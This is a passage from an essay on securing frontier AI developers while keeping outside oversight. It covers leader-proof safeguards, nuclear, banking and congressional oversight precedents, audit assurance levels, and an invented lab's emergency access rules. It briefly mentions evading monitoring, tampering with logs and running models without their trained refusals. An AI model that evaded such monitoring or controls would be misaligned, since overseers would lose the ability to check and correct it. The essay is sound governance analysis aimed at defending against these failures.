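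A merged project might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and that people are the leakiest part of any secure project. Suppose a merger increased the number of people with access to secrets from 600 to 2,000. Vetting would have to cut each person's risk of becoming a spy by 70 per cent to keep the expected number of spies the same. A spy might also learn the secrets of all the merged companies, unless the project kept them in strict compartments.

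Many of the advantages don't require a merger, because the government could vet staff and test defences at several companies. Forethought expects this to be good enough, but acknowledges that it could be wrong because its authors aren't security experts. If strong security turned out to be possible only in a single project, the case for one would be much better.

The clearest drawback of merging AI developers into a single project is the loss of rivals. A competing developer has the skill and the motive to expose a dangerous model, and competition pushes companies to sell their best systems instead of keeping them for their own use. With a single project, the army and the government would depend on one supplier, and there might be nobody outside it who knows enough to audit it.

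Aschenbrenner replies that countries control nuclear weapons through courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by giving private companies their own arsenals. These checks have lasted for centuries, whereas he says AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". That is a fair criticism of the companies, but generals can block an illegal order by refusing it only if they are needed to carry it out, and *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI could replace them.

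*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. China might well see a locked-down American project as a reason to build its own. This is a good reason to be careful about announcing a race, but it doesn't reduce the risk of espionage.

Forethought considers it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad on balance because it concentrates power. A better design might limit the project to training base models, which competing companies would then adapt and sell. But a government could abandon those limits once it no longer had rivals to worry about. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is more open to government leadership. It argues that if the first advanced AI project might grow into a world government, that is a reason to prefer a coalition of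 democracies working under a temporary agreement.

### Rules that leaders can't waive

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes controls like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. That chain of command is a poor model for restraining the person at the top, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. The two-person rule applies only to the officers who carry out the order, and it guards against one of them going rogue.

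A security perimeter also offers little protection against the leader who controls it. Guards and software check people against a list that the leader sets, and the security officer who would have to refuse her works for her. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that is robust against senior executives. The table applies this idea to some common measures.

| Measure | How a leader could get round it | What would bind her too |
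|---|---|---|
| Access list | She adds her own name | Someone she can't dismiss must approve changes |
| Two-party authorisation | She picks a loyal second approver | One approver must come from outside her chain of command |
| Access logs | She has staff delete or switch them off | Copies go automatically to the board |
| A model's trained refusals | She asks for a version without them | The company makes such versions only for approved tests, then deletes them |
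| Digital fingerprint of the weights | She replaces the model and the stored fingerprint | Several independent bodies keep copies of the fingerprint |

The choice of approvers matters more than their number. Suppose five people can approve the use of a model without its trained refusals, and any two are enough. If three of them owe their jobs to the chief executive, she can get both approvals from those three. Requiring four approvals would stop this, because at least one would have to come from the other two. But if each approver is reachable 90 per cent of the time, the company would fail to find four about one time in 12. A better rule is that any two can approve, as long as at least one is independent of her. The company would then lack the approvers it needs only about one time in 100.

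Stopping a model should be easier than starting one. If an agent is attacking a hospital's computers, any one of the five should be able to switch it off.

These rules also need protection from the leader. If the machines require two digital signatures to run the model, she can't waive the rule with an email. She could still order engineers to replace the machines, but that would take time and more people would find out. She could also dismiss the independent approvers unless that power belonged to another body. For a government project, Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring the legislature's approval to appoint or remove the top officials.

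They concede that such measures could slow work, that logs could become evidence against the company in court, and that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. The measures are probably easiest to adopt early, before anyone knows who will be in charge. After the firebombing, Altman wrote that he wanted "no one to have the ring", according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home*. A rule that he couldn't waive would restrict both him and whoever replaced him.

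## How can a hardened organisation keep outside oversight?

A rule that binds a company's leader needs an enforcer she doesn't control, and that person has to get past the company's security barriers to see what she is doing. If the company builds the barriers before it plans for overseers, a busy security officer has to approve every outside visit as an exception. The company can avoid much of this by making six decisions, in order, before it builds the barriers.

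### Six decisions

The company starts by deciding which facts an attacker could use. For each fact it wants to withhold, someone should have to name the attack that the fact would make easier.

It then publishes the rest. Under this rule, a security officer must justify each omission, whereas the incentives the 9/11 Commission described reward her for leaving things out.

Next, the company states each overseer's task, preferably as a question, because a task like "oversee safety" gives little idea of what access the overseer needs. An overseer asking "Did the company run every test it promised before the release?" needs test records and a few interviews. One asking "Could a saboteur have hidden a behaviour in this model?" needs white-box access.

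Once the task is settled, the company grants the least access that is enough for it. Security engineers call this least privilege. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists it first among ten principles for managing AI agents, and it suits human overseers too. The rule can also require a company to grant more access than it wanted to, as when only white-box access can answer the question.

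The company then logs what each overseer opened and what each one requested but was refused. The list of refusals may be more useful, because a company can cripple an inquiry through refusals that break no rule. Finally, the company sets a date, perhaps a year ahead, when it must review both the access and the secrecy.

A company that decides what access to give evaluators before it chooses their task will tend to choose a task that fits the access it is comfortable giving. Evaluators who get only a chat window, for example, will report only on what they can observe through it.

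### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. The modern version, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and that everything else should be treated as public knowledge. An army that loses a cipher machine can then change the key and carry on. Petitcolas adds that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

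Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. First, a defender can use different keys in different places, so losing one exposes only the places that use it. Second, a defender can calculate how hard a random key is to guess, whereas nobody can calculate how long a spy will take to learn a floor plan. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion keys a second, for example, would take about ten trillion years.

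Many of an AI company's defences satisfy the principle. Two-party authorisation still works when an attacker knows about it, and an egress limit still slows a thief who knows the rate. Knowing which traffic patterns set off an alarm would help the thief more, but the company can change those regularly, as it would change a key.

Physical and human defences often depend on keeping their details secret. Princeton CITP gives the example of a troopship, which a navy can't encrypt, so it has to keep the route secret. Likewise, an AI company can't move a weak wall overnight once an attacker knows about it. If a spy learns which employee approves access to the weights and that she has large debts, the company can't change those facts as easily as it could change a leaked password.

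In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe repeatedly and learn from each attempt. A hacker who fails to get through a firewall can try again a second later, unlike a burglar, who may go to prison after setting off an alarm. By this reasoning, a company shouldn't rely on secrecy to protect the service its customers use, but it has good reason to hide the route of a van carrying encrypted disks.

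Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* is more sceptical and questions whether the physical weak points of networks are unknown to attackers. This doubt is a good reason to repair weak points quickly, but hardly a reason to publish them before they are repaired.

Sometimes a company can publish how a physical security measure works and keep only one detail secret, much as a cipher can be public while its key is secret. For example, if guards check a room every hour on the hour, anyone who learns the timetable has almost an hour undisturbed. If a computer instead picks a random minute within each hour, the company can publish that rule. A burglar who needs 20 minutes and can't see the guards coming still has at least a 30 per cent chance of meeting one, whenever he starts.

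### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects sites whose owners have strong reasons for secrecy. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) collects the agency's rules, which spell out how to apply least access. The agency must keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed to be effective. It examines a plant's design as early as possible and picks "strategic points" where measurements will together give inspectors the information they need. Inspectors may not run the plant or direct its staff, and they may not reveal industrial secrets, even to unauthorised colleagues.

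In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The protocol also allows managed access, in which a host and the inspectors agree on how to protect sensitive information. The host might cover a machine or switch off some screens before the inspectors come in. But the arrangements must still let the inspectors do the work needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear activity. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting another part of the site.

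The International Atomic Energy Agency is independent because its member states fund it jointly and its inspectors answer to its director general, not to the country they inspect. But that country can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced.

The protocol was a response to inspectors' failure to detect a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. They discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, because yearly inspections of the country's declared sites had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. An evaluator who examines only the models a company shows her could miss others in the same way.

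Oversight is currently failing in Iran, which has kept inspectors out of its main enrichment sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has lost "continuity of knowledge" about 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and can't say where it is. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), a deputy foreign minister also suspects that the latest request for access is meant to find out how well American weapons worked. Iran has its own reasons to say this, but any host that thinks its inspectors' findings reach its enemies will want the inspectors out. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear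 watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November.

Much of this method depends on uranium being a physical substance. If the records list 440.9 kilograms and inspectors find 400, they know that 40.9 are missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original complete, so inspectors would find nothing missing. They could, however, track computing time in a similar way. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and if its logs account for only 6.9 million, inspectors can ask about the other 300,000. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and warn that it is hard to do well.

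### Resident bank examiners

American regulators station examiners at the largest banks year-round. Brundage and colleagues cite this as a precedent for embedded evaluators, who now work at some AI companies. Examiners can inspect any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose or dismiss them, and a senior examiner who leaves the regulator must wait a year before taking a job at a bank she recently examined. The regulator can also fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers.

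These powers haven't always been enough. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, got its funding from fees paid by the banks it supervised. The largest of these banks, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to a 2010 report by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the federal deposit insurer. The office's examiners repeatedly found bad lending, but the office mostly relied on the bank to correct it. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. In financial auditing, a single client that pays 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. An AI evaluator with three equal clients would get a third of its income from each.

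Examiners can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors couldn't have known this because examination findings are confidential. The secrecy is sensible because a published warning could make depositors withdraw their money all at once and cause a collapse.

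That purpose hardly applies to AI companies. Customers who read that a developer had ignored 31 findings might change supplier, but the company wouldn't collapse within days. The developer would still have a reason to hide the details of any weakness it hadn't repaired, but not the number of overdue findings. AI evaluators also have much weaker tools than bank examiners. They have no long-established accounting standards to apply and can't threaten to revoke a licence, so if a company ignores their findings, they can usually do little more than say so.

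### Cleared legislative committees

The US Senate and House of Representatives each have an intelligence committee that oversees secret work on the public's behalf. Each chamber created its committee in the 1970s, after investigations exposed abuses by the CIA and the FBI. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep these committees fully and currently informed. The agencies can't choose or remove the members, and Congress controls the agencies' budgets.

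A member can know a secret and still be unable to act on it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme that the government had disclosed to only a few members of Congress. He wasn't free to consult his staff or a lawyer. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt unable to evaluate the programme fully. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years later.

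For the committee's inquiry into CIA interrogations, staff had to read the agency's records on computers that the CIA supplied, in a building it controlled. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, although a later review board recommended no discipline. Embedded evaluators who use a developer's computers face the same risk. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages of its report, which ran to more than 6,000 pages.

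Congress doesn't fund AI companies, so a committee couldn't threaten their budgets, and its members may depend on the industry for donations. But a committee can compel people to testify, which private evaluators can't. Rockefeller's difficulty would probably be worse with AI, because few legislators could judge a training method without help. The committee would need its own cleared technical staff, and every member who receives a secret briefing should have the right to consult them.

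### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows from financial auditing and arms control. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. (RAND's SL1 to SL5 describe which attackers a company can stop.)

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
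|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, mostly querying one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests find | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Carelessness, and favourable results that the company picked out | Hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with white-box access and freedom to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
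| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if companies and governments invested quickly. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, but it can't reach AAL-3 while Anthropic withholds its models' architecture.

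The two scales conflict near the top, because AAL-3 lets outsiders examine everything while SL4 shuts most of them out. Brundage and colleagues suggest a solution used in company mergers. A firm that wants to buy a rival needs to see the rival's contracts, but if the deal fails, it will have learned a competitor's secrets. It therefore appoints a clean team, people who may read the contracts but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They work in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space. In an AI audit, a clean team of two people who work for no competitor could read the full architecture and tell the other auditors only whether the company's claims are true.

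If a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the company changes something important, such as the tools a model can use. This would discourage companies from passing an audit and loosening a filter afterwards.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. A $5 million annual audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and 0.025 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. The audit price is a loose estimate and excludes the time of the company's own staff, who may be harder to spare than the money.

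Capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they audit, is a more serious worry. Brundage and colleagues want payment that doesn't depend on the audited company, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the board that the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Several of these researchers work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea but also experience of the difficulties.

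The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Giving 12 developers six permanent auditors each would take 72 people who understand advanced models and have no stake in the companies that build them. Many of the best candidates own shares in a former employer, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of that company but let them do narrow technical tasks if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training university researchers. Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include people at leading developers, list evaluations "backed by secure access for independent third parties" as a research priority, which suggests that the methods also need more work.

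### From SL3 to SL4 at an invented company

Suppose a developer called Larkmoor has introduced RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and now expects foreign intelligence services to take an interest in it. At SL3, its outside evaluators connect from their own offices to an interface that measures the model's internal activity. SL4's rule against third-party access would, on a strict reading, end their work.

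Larkmoor decides that the evaluators' task is to find out whether its next model hides dangerous abilities. That requires white-box access, so Larkmoor vets four evaluators as thoroughly as its own researchers and gives them a room inside the perimeter. Because someone could object that the evaluators are still third parties, Larkmoor publishes its interpretation of the rule; a thief could learn almost nothing from it.

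Working in the new room could use up much of the evaluators' 20 business days. They usually change their testing software about five times as they learn more, and if each change needs a two-day security review during which they can't work, they lose ten days. To limit the delay, Larkmoor approves a standard set of tools in advance and doesn't count any day on which a review stops the work towards the 20. To avoid the Senate committee's problem, the evaluators encrypt their notes with a key that Larkmoor doesn't hold. Security staff can inspect anything that leaves the room but can't browse the notes.

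| Who | What they lose at SL4 | Substitute | Remaining gap | Sign that oversight has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, on the staff and at universities | Remote work on the newest model's internals | Staff work on site; universities get an older model outside the perimeter | Findings about the old model may not apply to the new one | Researchers stop proposing studies that need the new model |
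| Evaluators | Remote access, and freedom to change their tools | A room on site, approved tools, extra days | The company still controls the building and the machines | Refused requests pile up, or evaluators may not publish any findings |
| Regulator | Its own copies of the security documents | A reading room, and a signed summary to take away | Officials can't easily compare companies | The company keeps postponing visits, or officials stop asking for them |
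| Board | Full briefings for every director | Two cleared directors with a technical adviser of their own | The other directors have to trust those two | Directors learn of an accident from the press |
| Public | Detailed descriptions of the defences | A yearly statement on refusals, overdue findings and emergency access | Readers can't check the figures themselves | The statement omits a figure it gave the year before |

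How much a refusal matters depends on what was refused. If evaluators make 40 requests and Larkmoor refuses two, the refusals probably don't matter if both were for guard rotas, but they would matter a great deal if both concerned the only training run in which the model had behaved strangely. The yearly statement should therefore list the kinds of request the company refused, and the evaluators should be able to add a sentence of their own.

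### When an approver is absent

Under Larkmoor's SL4 rules, nobody may open the machines holding the weights without approval from someone outside the company's management. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm shows that a program is altering files beside the weights, and the usual approver is on a plane. Any engineer on duty can stop the model, but to find out what happened, someone has to open the machine, which requires approval.

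Larkmoor has two deputies for the approver. If none of the three answers within 15 minutes, the duty engineer and the duty security officer can together unlock an emergency account. For four hours, it lets them read logs, cut network connections and save evidence. They can't use it to copy the weights or to run a version of the model without its trained refusals, because both can wait until morning. Larkmoor keeps an encrypted backup at another site, so nobody would need to make a hurried copy even in a fire. Opening the account immediately alerts the board and the approvers, and the evaluators read its log within three days.

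The evaluators need a similar rule for when Larkmoor's staff are away. If they ask for records after an accident and nobody replies within 24 hours, Larkmoor counts the silence as a refusal in the yearly total. Otherwise the company could use staff absences to delay an awkward inquiry.

Staff can also start using an emergency route routinely. Suppose Larkmoor's staff make 400 requests a year that need outside approval, and each of the three approvers is reachable 90 per cent of the time. If their absences are independent, all three will be unreachable for one request in 1,000, or about once every two and a half years. Holidays and conferences will make absences coincide more often, so a few emergency openings a year would not be worrying. If the log shows 30 in a year, staff are probably using the emergency account to avoid asking for approval.
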